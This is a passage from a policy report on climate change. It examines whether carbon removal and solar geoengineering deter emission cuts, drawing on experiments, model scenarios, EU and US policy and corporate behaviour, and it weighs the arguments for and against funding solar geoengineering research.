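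The closest laboratory match for carbon removal is therefore a game with a harmless remedy. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, describe one in which four "citizens" with 100 tokens each had to pay in 160 between them or lose everything. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could not pay in, but could use a free remedy that would either remove the threat or do nothing. Its chance of working ranged from 10% to 90%. Citizens learned whether the policymaker had used it, but not its chance of working that time.

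Citizens paid in about the same amount whether or not the policymaker had used the remedy. In a second experiment, some citizens knew nothing about its possible odds of success and could have imagined it was sure to work, yet they didn't pay less. Groups that never heard of the remedy paid only very slightly more than the rest. Because the odds were unknown, citizens could expect to earn most by continuing to pay. The game therefore tests whether people cut their payments too much when a remedy appears. It can't show what they would do if they had good reason to expect the remedy to work.

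### Ministers, lobbyists and firms

In nearly all of these experiments, the participants were members of the public or students, almost all of them American, who had little or nothing to gain from delay. A minister who postpones a carbon tax avoids a fight with industry, and a steel company that plans to buy removals in 2045 can put off paying for a cleaner furnace. Neither has to change anyone's opinion about climate change, so voters could support cuts as strongly as ever while governments carried out plans that count on future removal.

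Lobbyists also choose their own wording. Antoan and colleagues conclude that fears of moral hazard should not discourage research on solar geoengineering, as long as the public hears realistic messages. A company that wants to keep selling oil has no reason to supply such messages. The optimistic text in Raimi's 2019 experiment is a better guide to its advertising than a balanced text, and a real campaign can last for years. Gernot Wagner, co-author of the Facebook study, had already warned in a brief that interest groups would use geoengineering as another reason to do too little about emissions (*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*).

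Surveys of experts don't fill this gap, because experts advise governments but don't have to win elections or pay for new equipment. Merk and Wagner cite a 2019 survey by Merk and two colleagues in which laypeople showed signs of moral hazard and climate engineering experts did not. They also cite Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger, who found that experts were less inclined to support solar geoengineering the worse they expected climate damage to be, but that this changed when they expected the damage to hit their own country.

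The policymakers in the game are the closest these experiments come to testing people in power, and they were too cautious. When the remedy had a 90% chance of working, 99% of them used it. When it had a 10% chance, only 39% did, although it cost nothing and could do no harm. Andrews and colleagues think the others expected citizens to stop paying, but the citizens kept paying. Fear that a remedy will deter people from cutting emissions could therefore lead a government to hold back something useful.

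But these policymakers were online volunteers who would lose their own 60 tokens if the group failed, and they had no power to reduce what the citizens paid. Real ministers can weaken emissions rules, and most will have left office before the damage arrives. Merk and Wagner suggest that the outcome may depend more on what policymakers believe about public opinion, and on vested interests, than on how citizens respond. A minister could weaken emissions cuts after wrongly assuming that voters have lost interest in them.

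## Examine what governments and companies have done

Studying what governments and companies do is a more direct way to look for deterrence than running experiments on voters. Carton, Hougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?*, review the dispute over carbon removal. They find that researchers widely recognise deterrence in climate models but disagree about whether it happens in the real world. Those who study individuals' choices define deterrence narrowly, which tends to leave out the interests of industries and governments. Carton and colleagues want researchers to count more kinds of conduct as evidence of delay.

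A wider definition makes it easier to mistake an excuse for a cause. One check is to ask what would probably have happened without the long shot. If a government would have cut emissions just as slowly, the long shot gave it an excuse but did not slow the cuts.

### Climate scenarios

Climate scenarios come from computer models of the economy, the energy system and the climate. Modellers typically set a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can emit this century for a given amount of warming, and look for the cheapest way to stay within it. Many let the world exceed the budget for a few decades as long as it removes the excess by 2100. They also discount later costs, usually at 5–6% a year, according to *The role of the discount rate for emission pathways and negative emissions* (Emmerling, Drouet et al., 2019).

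Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide in 50 years will cost $300. Discounted at 5% a year, that is $26 today, so in a model, waiting is cheaper than paying $60 to cut a tonne now. At 2%, the same removal costs $111 in today's money, and cutting now is cheaper.

Emmerling and colleagues modeled how the discount rate affects overshoot of a 1,000 GtCO2 carbon budget. At a 5% rate, the world exceeded the budget and later had to remove CO2 equal to 46% of it. At 2%, the share fell to 16%, or about 300 GtCO2 less removal, and today's carbon price rose from $21 to $55 a tonne. The rate matters much more when removal is plentiful. Each one-point increase in the rate added about 12 percentage points to the overshoot if the model included both direct air capture and bioenergy with carbon storage, but less than 2 points if it included neither. They argue for a lower rate, partly because later generations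 will bear most of the climate damage, which these scenarios typically leave out.

Grant et al. (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, ran one model with and without carbon removal for a warming limit of about 1.75°C. The table shows the results for 2030.

| Discount rate | CO2 emissions with removal | CO2 emissions without removal | Fossil share of final energy, with and without |
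|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 Gt | 10.7 Gt | 56% and 33% |
| 3% | 24.2 Gt | 11.4 Gt | 61% and 35% |
| 5% | 28.6 Gt | 12.1 Gt | 65% and 37% |

In the model, removal that works lowers the cost of meeting the limit from about 3% of world output over the century to 1%, and avoids a peak of 5–6% in the mid-2030s. But those runs assume that everyone knows in advance whether removal will be available. When Grant et al. gave it a 20% chance of failing, the cheapest plan cut 2030 emissions to about 12 Gt, nearly as low as if removal did not exist, because the model had no way to meet the limit if removal failed after a decade of delay. For a 2°C limit, which leaves more room for mistakes, the same chance of failure required a much smaller extra cut.

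They also modeled a future in which large-scale carbon removal is always ten years away. Each decade, governments cut emissions less because they expect removal, and it fails to arrive. Emissions overshoot the budget by more than 400 GtCO2, which adds about 0.3°C of warming. In the opposite case, governments cut emissions as if removal would never come, then add it when it does. Warming at the end of the century is then about 1.2°C, and the cost is 20% higher than that of meeting the 1.75°C limit without removal.

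Climate scenarios increasingly included carbon removal. In *The Carbon Removal Obligation*, Bednar (2025) traces the lowest warming by 2100 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports showed as feasible. It fell from around 3°C in 2001 to 2–2.4°C in 2007 and to 1.5–1.7°C in the report of 2013–14, the last before the Paris Agreement. Emissions grew throughout, so the lower figures depended mostly on the assumption that people would remove carbon later.

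The newest scenarios rely more heavily on cuts, at least at first. *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios* (Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gathers runs from eight global modelling teams. In these runs, cuts account for 84% of the reduction needed to reach net-zero carbon dioxide, and removal accounts for 16%. Removal continues after that and totals 841 GtCO2 by 2100, or about 21 years of current emissions. Roughly 380 GtCO2 of that comes from the newer methods, which so far remove almost no carbon dioxide.

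Gidden and colleagues also modelled a ten-year delay in stronger cuts. Warming peaks about 0.15°C higher, and removal in 2100 has to reach 23.6 GtCO2 a year instead of 15.3. But governments that delay cuts in these scenarios also delay expanding removal, which reaches only 7.0 GtCO2 a year in 2050, compared with 8.8 in the ambitious scenario.

All this shows deterrence only in models, whose results follow from the modellers' assumptions. Actual emissions have not followed even the paths that count on removal. Grant et al.'s least demanding path had emissions falling by about 3% a year in the 2020s, but they have stayed at around 40 GtCO2 a year. Without removal in the models, governments would probably have cut emissions no faster, but scientists would have had to tell them years earlier that 1.5°C was out of reach. It is unclear whether that would have spurred governments to act or led them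 to pick a weaker goal. Including removal in the models did make the gap between promises and policies harder to see.

### National net-zero plans

A net-zero target requires a country to remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that countries now remove about 2.2 GtCO2 a year, nearly all of it in forests and soils. Their pledges would raise that to 2.5 GtCO2 in 2030 and 3.6 GtCO2 in 2050, compared with 8.8 GtCO2 in the most ambitious scenarios.

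Governments are therefore planning for much less removal than the modelled scenarios require, and most of the planned growth is in trees and soils. According to Edwards and colleagues, only about a third of countries mention the newer methods in their mid-century strategies. If ministers were relying on direct air capture to replace emissions cuts, their plans should contain far more of it.

However, the plans are too vague to rule it out. Governments rarely separate removal from cuts, and the baselines can change a lot. Indonesia's 2025 plan puts its 2019 land-use emissions at 221 million tonnes, but the inventory it filed less than a year earlier put them at 819 million. The difference is more than 40% of the growth in removal that all countries together have pledged by 2050. Lamb and colleagues also doubt that many of the pledges are credible, and find that few large economies have a believable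 plan for expanding removal.

Nobody knows how to end all emissions from some sources, such as farming, so a target of zero emissions without carbon removal was never a realistic alternative to net zero. Before net zero became the standard, governments promised partial cuts. British law required an 80% cut by 2050 until Parliament replaced that target with net zero in 2019. The possibility of removal probably helped ministers accept the stricter target, but it also let them fall back on an unspecified amount of removal.

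### The European Union's 2040 target

In March 2026 the EU adopted a binding target to cut net greenhouse gas emissions by 90% from 1990 levels by 2040. The target counts emissions after subtracting removals, and up to five percentage points of the cut can come from credits for reductions the EU pays for in other countries. Oeko-Institut's *The proposed 2040 climate target for the EU* works out what the target means for Europe's emissions before removals are subtracted, using removal figures from the European Commission's analysis.

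| Step in the calculation, for 2040 | Million tonnes of CO2-equivalent |
|---|---|
| Net emissions under the 90% target | 473 |
| Added by foreign credits | 236 |
| Added by removal in forests and soils | 289 |
| Added by permanent removal, including direct air capture | 37 |
| Gross emissions | about 1,034 |

Gross emissions would be only 79% below the 1990 level. Foreign credits and forests account for more than 90% of the difference between the net and gross figures, and long-shot technologies account for about 7%. Oeko-Institut also notes that the EU's scientific advisers had recommended a domestic cut of 90–95%, with no foreign credits.

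The EU's 2040 climate target became looser on its way into law because of foreign credits, not carbon removal. According to Zero Emissions Platform's *The 2040 EU Climate Target*, the Commission said in 2024 that remaining emissions in 2040 should be under 850 million tonnes and removal up to 400 million. Oeko-Institut calculates that under the law, emissions are about 180 million tonnes above the 850 million limit and removal is lower than the Commission's figure. Foreign credits account for more than the whole increase in emissions.

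The planned quantity of removal is also unclear. *Leaning on uncertainty* (2026), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, criticises the Commission for never explaining the 400 million figure and says it matches none of the scenarios in the Commission's analysis. *Divide to deliver* (2025), by Carbon Gap, a group that promotes removal, interprets the Commission's analysis as including 75 million tonnes of permanent removal, twice Oeko-Institut's number, and estimates that the EU will need 104–278 million.

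One clause in the law, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), does carry the risk of substitution and failure. If forests and soils absorb much less carbon than planned, the Commission must propose measures, which can include adjusting the 2040 target by up to the shortfall. It must also ensure that other sectors don't have to make up the difference. So if removal falls short, Europe could lower its target instead of cutting more. The clause covers only natural removal, but a government could easily copy it for direct air capture.

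The EU's carbon market shows the same issue at an earlier stage. The market caps the number of emission permits, called allowances. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the cap's annual decline from 4.4% at the end of this decade to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) adds that 250 million tonnes of permanent removal would give industry "more breathing space", because the EU could issue more allowances.

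Bednar, Höglund and colleagues (2023), in *The role of carbon dioxide removal in contributing to the long-term goal*, had warned against a single market in which companies freely trade removals against cuts. In their scenarios, it risked delaying cuts and increasing the overshoot. The Commission's narrower version limits the quantity of removals and accepts only permanent removal inside the EU, and the Commission would buy the removals itself.

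The Commission would very probably have slowed the cap even without removal. Dwyer (2026) reports in *Q&A* that ten countries, including Italy, Hungary and Poland, had called the market an "existential risk" for key industries, and that steel and chemical companies complained about its cost. The environmental group WWF estimates that the proposals would allow 2 billion extra tonnes of emissions, and a Green member of the European Parliament puts the figure at 1.4 billion. Even if those totals include all 250 million tonnes of removal allowances, the allowances make up between an eighth and a fifth of them.

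Removal could still do damage if the EU issues the extra allowances before anyone has stored the carbon. According to ICAP (2026), a forum for governments that run carbon markets, the proposal would lower the cap by 2.7% a year from 2036 if good foreign credits turn out to be unavailable. A shortage of credits would therefore tighten the limit on emissions, which is the reverse of the rule for forests.

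### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The United States is a useful case because a government hostile to climate policy had to decide on each technology separately. In July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law. The table shows what it did to tax credits that Congress had created or enlarged in 2022. Amounts per tonne are maximums.

| Technology | Tax credit under the 2025 law |
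|---|---|
| Wind and solar farms | Only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or open by the end of 2027 |
| New nuclear, geothermal and fusion plants | In full for projects that start construction by the end of 2033, then phased out |
| Carbon capture | Kept at $85 a tonne for storage, and raised from $60 to $85 for oil recovery |
| Direct air capture | Kept at $180 a tonne for storage, and raised from $130 to $180 for oil recovery |
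| Electric cars | Ended on 30 September 2025 |

By contrast, the Department of Energy cancelled 24 grant awards worth $3.7 billion in May 2025, most of them for carbon capture and cleaner factories. In the same month the White House asked Congress to cut about $2.6 billion from research on energy efficiency and renewables and $408 million from nuclear research. It also wanted to cancel more than $15 billion of infrastructure money and stop funding several purposes, including removing carbon dioxide from the air. Congress did not accept research cuts on that scale, and the government later restored the money for regional air capture hubs.

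Long shots did better than wind and solar in the tax code, but carbon capture and removal lost grants, as wind and solar did. The administration rejected the climate case for both wind power and carbon capture, and did not claim that capture would make up for the lost wind farms. It wanted more fossil fuel production and savings to help pay for tax cuts. It favored nuclear and geothermal power because they run in any weather, and oil companies could earn the larger capture credits by using captured carbon dioxide to push out more oil.

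Congress would almost certainly have ended the wind and solar credits even if carbon capture and fusion had not existed. But keeping some clean energy credits may have made it easier for several Republican lawmakers who had defended them to vote for the law, which passed the Senate only on the vice-president's casting vote. That is a guess about motives, and it concerns nuclear and geothermal power, which cut emissions themselves.

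Events in the United States also weaken the case that long-shot technologies would protect against political failure. Direct air capture depends on public money, so a government that loses interest in cutting emissions can stop funding it too. When the country left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, Lamb and colleagues stopped counting its net-zero target, which lowered their total for carbon removal pledged worldwide for 2050 by about 700 million tonnes a year.

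### Companies

Vicki Hollub, Occidental Petroleum's chief executive, said at an energy conference in Houston in March 2023 that direct air capture would help preserve the oil industry and give it "a license to continue to operate for the 60, 70, 80 years" that the world would need it.

The remark is strong evidence of Occidental's motive but weaker evidence that air capture prolongs the oil industry, because Occidental would be pumping oil whether or not it owned an air capture company. Even running at maximum capacity for a full year, its Stratos plant would offset only about 1.2 million barrels of oil (at 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide a barrel), roughly two days of the company's production. If air capture extends the industry's life, it will do so by leading lawmakers and investors to expect it to offset more than that.

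The way companies and governments talk about carbon removal leaves room for delaying emissions cuts. Markusson et al., in *Beyond ‘doing both’*, collected public statements and found that a common one was that the world needs both removal and cuts, with no indication of how much of each. They contrast this with clearer statements, such as a Swiss government office's warning that removal "is not a panacea". Like Bourban, they think the mere expectation of removal can delay cuts, but they concede that promoters of a new technology can hardly avoid exaggerating. Their examples show how calling for both can serve as an excuse, though a company that stopped doing so might not cut its emissions any faster.

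Companies have promised more carbon removal than governments have. Edwards and colleagues find that corporate announcements total more than 5 GtCO2 of removal a year by 2050, but they give these announcements low credibility.

A more direct test is whether companies that buy carbon credits cut their own emissions less. Most credits pay for avoided emissions, such as forests left standing, and only a small share pay for removal, but both kinds can tempt a company to cut less. Trove Research, a firm that sold data on carbon markets, compared more than 4,000 companies in 2023 and found that heavy users of credits were cutting emissions by roughly 6% a year, against 3% for the rest. Niklas Stolz and Benedict Probst studied 89 large oil, car and airline companies in *The negligible role of carbon offsetting in corporate climate strategies* (2025) and found no significant difference between those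 that used credits and those that didn't. Most of the companies spent very little on credits compared with their capital investment.

Neither result fits the simple claim that buying credits makes companies do less to cut their own emissions. But companies that care about the climate, or want to look as if they do, are more likely both to buy credits and to cut emissions, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would have cut more if credits had not been available.

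Microsoft, the main customer for carbon removal, shows how hard that is to judge even for a single firm. It has promised to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, yet it reported in 2025 that its emissions had risen by about 23% since 2020, mainly because it was building data centres. Demand for computing drove that construction, and Microsoft would probably have built most of the data centres without removal. But it would have lost a way to keep its promise while growing, so it would most likely have made a weaker climate pledge.

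In October 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, openly argued for pursuing technology in place of emissions cuts. He predicted that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and said "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Critics replied that AI data centres are certain to produce emissions, while AI might not solve the problem.

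## Decide whether to fund solar geoengineering research

Solar geoengineering research costs so little that it would barely show up in a climate budget. Britain's programme, the largest publicly funded one, costs £56.8 million, roughly 0.15% of what governments spent on energy research in 2025 alone. The normal way to divide a budget, comparing what the next dollar would achieve in each use, therefore doesn't help much. Opponents worry about what the research could lead to, whatever it costs.

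### How it would cool the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection imitates large volcanic eruptions. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather, where it would form tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. Winds there would spread the droplets around the globe, and they would reflect some sunlight back into space. Lower in the atmosphere, rain would wash the droplets out within days or weeks. In the stratosphere they fall within about two years, according to the University of Chicago's *Reflecting Sunlight May Be More Cost-Effective Than Cutting Methane* (2026), so aircraft would have to keep replacing them.

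The best evidence that solar geoengineering works is the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next year or two. According to Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky*, a quarter of that amount every year might slow warming and even cool the planet a bit. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) estimates that cooling the planet by 1°C by 2050 would take one to ten million tonnes of sulphur a year. Sulphur makes up half the weight of sulphur dioxide, so that means 2–20 million tonnes of the gas, or up to about one Pinatubo every year.

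Marine cloud brightening works lower in the atmosphere and over smaller areas. Ships spray seawater beneath low clouds, and the drops dry into salt particles on which cloud water condenses. The same amount of water is spread across more, smaller droplets, which reflect more light. The salt falls out within days, so the cooling is patchy and lasts only as long as the ships keep spraying.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, says in its review *Solar radiation modification* (2025) that both methods could only mask the effects of greenhouse gases. The oceans would keep acidifying, because about a quarter of the carbon dioxide people emit dissolves in them and forms carbonic acid. This makes it harder for corals and shellfish to build their skeletons.

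Solar geoengineering could start cooling the planet within months, but the cooling would be uneven and would also change rainfall. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, explains that climate models give conflicting projections of whether some regions would get wetter or drier. Some of that uncertainty comes from how the models represent clouds and winds, which research might improve, but some comes from chaotic swings in the climate itself, which research cannot remove.

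Sulphuric acid droplets also speed up the reactions that destroy ozone, which is one reason some researchers are looking at mineral particles instead. *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) examines how such minerals react with gases in the stratosphere. Three of its authors work for Stardust, a company that is developing solar geoengineering technology.

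### What happens if the spraying stops

Somebody would have to keep replacing the particles for as long as carbon dioxide stays high. If spraying offset just 0.5°C of warming, the world would have to remove 1,000 GtCO2 before it could stop spraying without that warming returning, by UNEP's rule of 0.1°C for every 200 GtCO2. At 10 GtCO2 a year, more than four times what countries remove now, that would take a century.

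If the spraying stopped before then, the particles would fall out of the air and the hidden warming would appear, which researchers call termination shock. Ted Nordhaus, who founded the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technology, expects most of the rise to come within one to five years. If spraying had been hiding 1°C of warming and 0.8°C of it came back in five years, the world would warm at 1.6°C a decade, more than six times today's rate. In Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, Nordhaus warns that harvests could fall sharply almost overnight and that the Asian and African monsoons might be disrupted.

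The size of the shock depends on how much warming the spraying offsets, so stopping a small programme would be much less dangerous than stopping a large one. A short interruption would do little harm, because the particles already in the air would keep reflecting sunlight while crews repaired the aircraft. A dangerous stop would require something like a war or an economic collapse that kept every capable country from flying for years.

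The hidden warming grows if emissions continue, though. If a government used spraying to hold the temperature steady while the world kept emitting at today's rate, the spraying would hide about another 1°C every fifty years. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on how the technology would affect the economy and asset prices, describes this as a catastrophic risk that builds up after deployment starts.

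### Who could do it, and how much

Solar geoengineering reverses the free-rider problem, because it is so cheap that whichever country wants the most cooling can impose it on everyone. Gernot Wagner calls this the "free-driver" effect in *Geoengineering: The Gamble*.

In an invented example, three countries want different amounts of cooling, and the harm to each equals the square of the difference between the amount it wants and the amount it gets.

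| Cooling | Harm to A, which wants none | Harm to B, which wants 0.2°C | Harm to C, which wants 1°C | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.4°C, the best compromise | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 1°C, because C acts alone | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.64 |

A compromise does the least harm. But if country C acts alone, the three countries together end up worse off than with no cooling.

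The example assumes that A and B can't stop C, and researchers disagree about how realistic that is. Many countries could afford to act alone, according to *Cooling the planet on credit*, an article from the European Corporate Governance Institute. *The Geoengineering Put* adds that a credible threat from one vulnerable country might push others to organise a joint deployment first.

*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?*, published by Harvard's Salata Institute in November 2026, reports the more reassuring finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the planet's temperature.

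Horton and colleagues explained in 2025 why money isn't the main barrier to deploying solar geoengineering. Their scenario of 1°C of cooling by 2050 would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which a large economy could afford. But it would also take perhaps a hundred to several hundred high-altitude aircraft of a kind that doesn't exist. Only about ten countries have companies that could develop them: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil. These companies depend so heavily on their governments that they would be unlikely to build the fleet against a government's wishes, so a billionaire is unlikely to deploy solar geoengineering alone.

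The country would also need airfields in the tropics or subtropics on both sides of the equator, and enough power to resist everyone who objected. Horton and colleagues think only the United States and China have that much power. They think it is impossible to know in the abstract whether either could stop the other, and warn that a dispute between them could be very dangerous.

Their conclusion is about a large, fast programme, which they don't consider sensible themselves. Smaller programmes would need less. According to SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI*, modified versions of existing aircraft could spray at lower altitudes near the poles. But Wake Smith, one of Horton's two co-authors, told Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that the airports alone would cost about $15 billion and that only the largest economies could afford it.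 Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider whether environmental groups or other private actors could carry out solar geoengineering with many small balloons.

Horton (2026), in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics*, suggests that a government might also want a large, conspicuous programme to show off its power.

If the Harvard finding is right, supporters of research can't rely so heavily on the threat of a rogue state, and opponents can't easily claim that a grant for climate modelling would put the technology within anyone's reach. It would also mean that two countries could make the decision for most others.

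### Research as insurance

A government that might want to lower a peak in warming around 2050 has to allow time for research and then for building aircraft. If each took ten years (round numbers, not forecasts), a programme that started now would be ready in 2046.

Supporters add that a government in an emergency will decide with whatever knowledge it has. *Cooling the planet on credit* argues for research on these grounds, though its authors don't yet know whether anyone should deploy the technology. If deployment could be catastrophic, they want to find out before a country suffering from extreme heat tries it.

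Countries that would never spray anything also have a reason to fund research. Trish Lavery, who led a study of how the decision might be made, said such a country "might want to know what it means if it's done to you". After a failed monsoon, for example, it would need measurements and trained scientists to judge whether another country's spraying was responsible.

In September 2026 a leading scientist told a panel in New York that governments should treat solar geoengineering as a serious option, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (Frontiers, 2026). The lack of a known showstopper risk is only weak evidence of safety while models still disagree about rainfall.

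There is also some evidence that poor countries could benefit most. *Regional Economic Impacts and Emission Responses under Solar Radiation Modification* (Bjordal, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) compared a future with solar geoengineering to one without it. With geoengineering, most countries did better economically, only a few did worse, and low-income countries tended to gain the most. But emissions were also higher, which is an example of mitigation deterrence even when the technology works, and the model leaves out further harm those emissions might cause.

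### The case for a ban

A group of academics proposed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement in 2022, and more than 600 academics have since backed it. Its five commitments include ending public funding for developing the technology, banning outdoor experiments and refusing to grant patents. The group believes that today's international institutions can't govern solar geoengineering fairly or effectively.

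Much of the case against funding this research rests on lock-in, the tendency of projects to become harder to stop as more people depend on them. A research grant creates specialists, who propose a field test, and a successful test attracts companies with something to sell. In Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), the climate scientist Katharine Ricke said that anxiety about experiments is well founded because people fear "what they will lead to next and next and next". After deployment, the lock-in becomes physical because stopping would cause termination shock.

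Another objection is that the harm could be unequal. The countries with the aircraft would choose how much aerosol to release, and a resulting shift in rainfall could hurt farmers who had no say in the decision. The climate science and policy institute Climate Analytics argues in *Solar radiation modification* that there is "no such thing as a just and safe governance framework" for the technology.

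Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors gave the ban a legal basis in November 2026. The University of Amsterdam sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. International law obliges countries to take due care not to cause harm, and recent opinions from international courts have confirmed that precaution is part of that duty.
2. Precaution normally holds back an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable.
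3. For solar geoengineering, only full-scale use could supply the evidence, and full-scale use would impose the very risks in question.
4. Countries should therefore not develop, test outdoors or use the technology.

Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors also find four misconceptions in ten years of prominent assessments. In their view, assessors assume that research can solve problems that aren't caused by gaps in knowledge, and that precaution permits experiments instead of restricting them. Assessors also treat calls for restrictions as attempts to silence debate, and taking part in research oversight as equivalent to having the power to decide. The group finds all four in UNEP's working paper of May 2026, which reached a negative verdict on the technology but described continued research under global coordination as prudent.

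Ted Nordhaus opposes even research, but for a different reason. He used to support it, and he thinks climate damage so far has been marginal, so he shares little with the academics behind the ban. He objects to keeping the technology in reserve for an emergency. No clear threshold separates an emergency from ordinary bad weather, he argues, and politicians who want a cheap answer could declare an emergency whenever it suited them. He therefore expects the technology to be used in a "fake emergency" before a real one. Most climate scientists would dispute his view of the damage, but his argument about emergencies doesn't depend on it.

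### How each side answers the other

Supporters of research have a good answer to the third step of the legal argument. A small test can show how quickly droplets clump together or what they do to ozone, and these results could be enough to rule out a particular method. No small test could show what spraying would do to the monsoon, because a change big enough to measure would amount to deployment. Supporters can also point out that the UN climate convention treats precaution as a reason to act. It tells countries not to let a lack of full scientific certainty delay cost-effective measures against serious climate harm.

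They also say that a ban on public money would leave the field to private companies and to governments that publish nothing. The ban's supporters reply that their proposal would also ban patents and outdoor experiments, removing much of a company's reason to invest. But the proposal works only in countries that sign it, and those would have to include the two that could act against everyone else's wishes.

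Opponents reply to the insurance argument that political agreement is missing, and that more climate science can't supply it. They add that fire insurance doesn't make most people careless with fire, whereas a research programme could make politicians more relaxed about emissions. The experiments on public support found little sign that voters react this way, but they didn't test ministers or oil companies.

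The two sides disagree more about technology than about basic science. Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors would leave atmospheric and climate research unrestricted, and that research covers much of what a country needs to detect someone else's spraying. Better measurements of volcanic particles and monsoon rainfall would serve both sides.

### Money, firms and rules

Britain funds solar geoengineering research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. Its Exploring Climate Cooling programme supports scientific projects, some with small outdoor experiments, and studies of who would make decisions about the technology. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) summarises the findings of two of the decision-making studies.

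Lavery's team at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, worked with more than 250 people and 22 experts on four stories set in 2036. In one, an international agreement on restraint comes under pressure. In another, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In a third, misinformation threatens an Arctic research programme. In the fourth, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether the accusation is true. The experts did not find it plausible to defend deployment without faster emissions cuts, according to the centre's *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), which also calls for a credible way to stop.

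The other study ran three two-day crisis simulations with 35 academics, campaigners and policy specialists, who played governments and other parties with their own aims and red lines. They did not agree on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosol injection in any of the three. Rivalry and sovereignty drove the talks more than the climate did, and players representing governments used the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. The other players often overlooked the scientists, especially early on.

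The role-play is limited evidence because it had only three runs and its 35 participants were not diplomats, but real diplomats have done no better. Countries have brought two resolutions on solar geoengineering to the UN Environment Assembly and adopted neither. The second, in 2024, would have set up an expert group to study benefits and risks. Its sponsors withdrew it for lack of consensus, while some countries in the global South asked for a non-use agreement instead, according to PreventionWeb's *Not such a bright idea*.

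Private investment is outpacing regulation. In October 2025, Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, was reported to be getting $60 million from Lowercarbon Capital and other investors, a sum comparable to Britain's whole programme (Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, *Solar geoengineering for profit*).

Peterson and Nicholson report in *SRM Governance Horizons* (2025) that the company wants its system to be deployable by 2030. In April 2026 the company published voluntary principles, but researchers criticised it in The Atlantic for not disclosing what its particles are made of, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (April'2026)* (2026). A company with investors to repay has a stronger interest than a university in somebody eventually buying the product.

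Supporters of the field have also become more open about it. In October 2026 Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit, held a three-day summit in Reykjavik on deliberately intervening in the climate. More than 250 people from six continents attended. According to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), participants were deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Joshua Elliott, Renaissance's chief scientist, said they were meeting now because climate policy had failed, and called Donald Trump's second election "a nail in the coffin".

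No treaty specifically bans solar geoengineering. The nearest thing is a 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity treaty, which the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor calls a de facto moratorium. The decision isn't binding, it makes an exception for small scientific studies, and the United States never joined the treaty. The EU's chief scientific advisers recommended a moratorium on use in 2024. Some American states, including Tennessee and Florida, have banned the practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) argues that such bans also stop responsible research, and its title implies that conspiracy theories inspired them.

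Rules for research are mostly voluntary. In February 2026 the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, announced a platform to help institutions show how they make decisions and manage risks. ARIA intends to be the first institution to adopt its principles, according to NRDC's *Global Partners Announce New Platform to Put Research Governance Principles into Practice*. India's government think tank has set up a working group on the risks and on a governance framework, so work on the subject is no longer limited to rich countries.

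### The choices open to a funder

**No funding** makes most sense for a funder who thinks that lock-in is the main danger or that the technology could never be governed fairly. It also keeps a small foundation out of a bitter dispute without harming its other work. But one funder's refusal won't stop Stardust or a superpower from pursuing the technology, and it leaves fewer independent scientists to check their claims.

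**Modelling only** covers computer simulations, studies of past eruptions, monitoring of the stratosphere and work on law and politics. It releases nothing into the air and builds no deployment equipment. Much of it would be useful even if nobody ever sprayed anything, and Wewerinke-Singh and her co-authors would allow some of it. Its weakness is that modellers often assume careful, uninterrupted deployment by cooperating governments. A funder could ask them to model a badly run programme too, with two rival sprayers or a sudden stop.

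**Small outdoor tests under public rules** could measure things that modellers have to assume, such as the size of the droplets that form behind an aircraft. The amount of material released can be tiny compared with ordinary pollution, so the direct physical risk is low. Public trust is harder to secure. In 2024 the city council in Alameda, California, stopped University of Washington researchers' tests of a sea-salt sprayer on a retired aircraft carrier. Size alone doesn't settle which tests are acceptable, and the Centre for Climate Repair's *New paper* (2026) challenges the simple division into small and large experiments. A funder should be able to name the question a test would answer and the result that would count against the method; otherwise, the test is mainly a step towards the next one.

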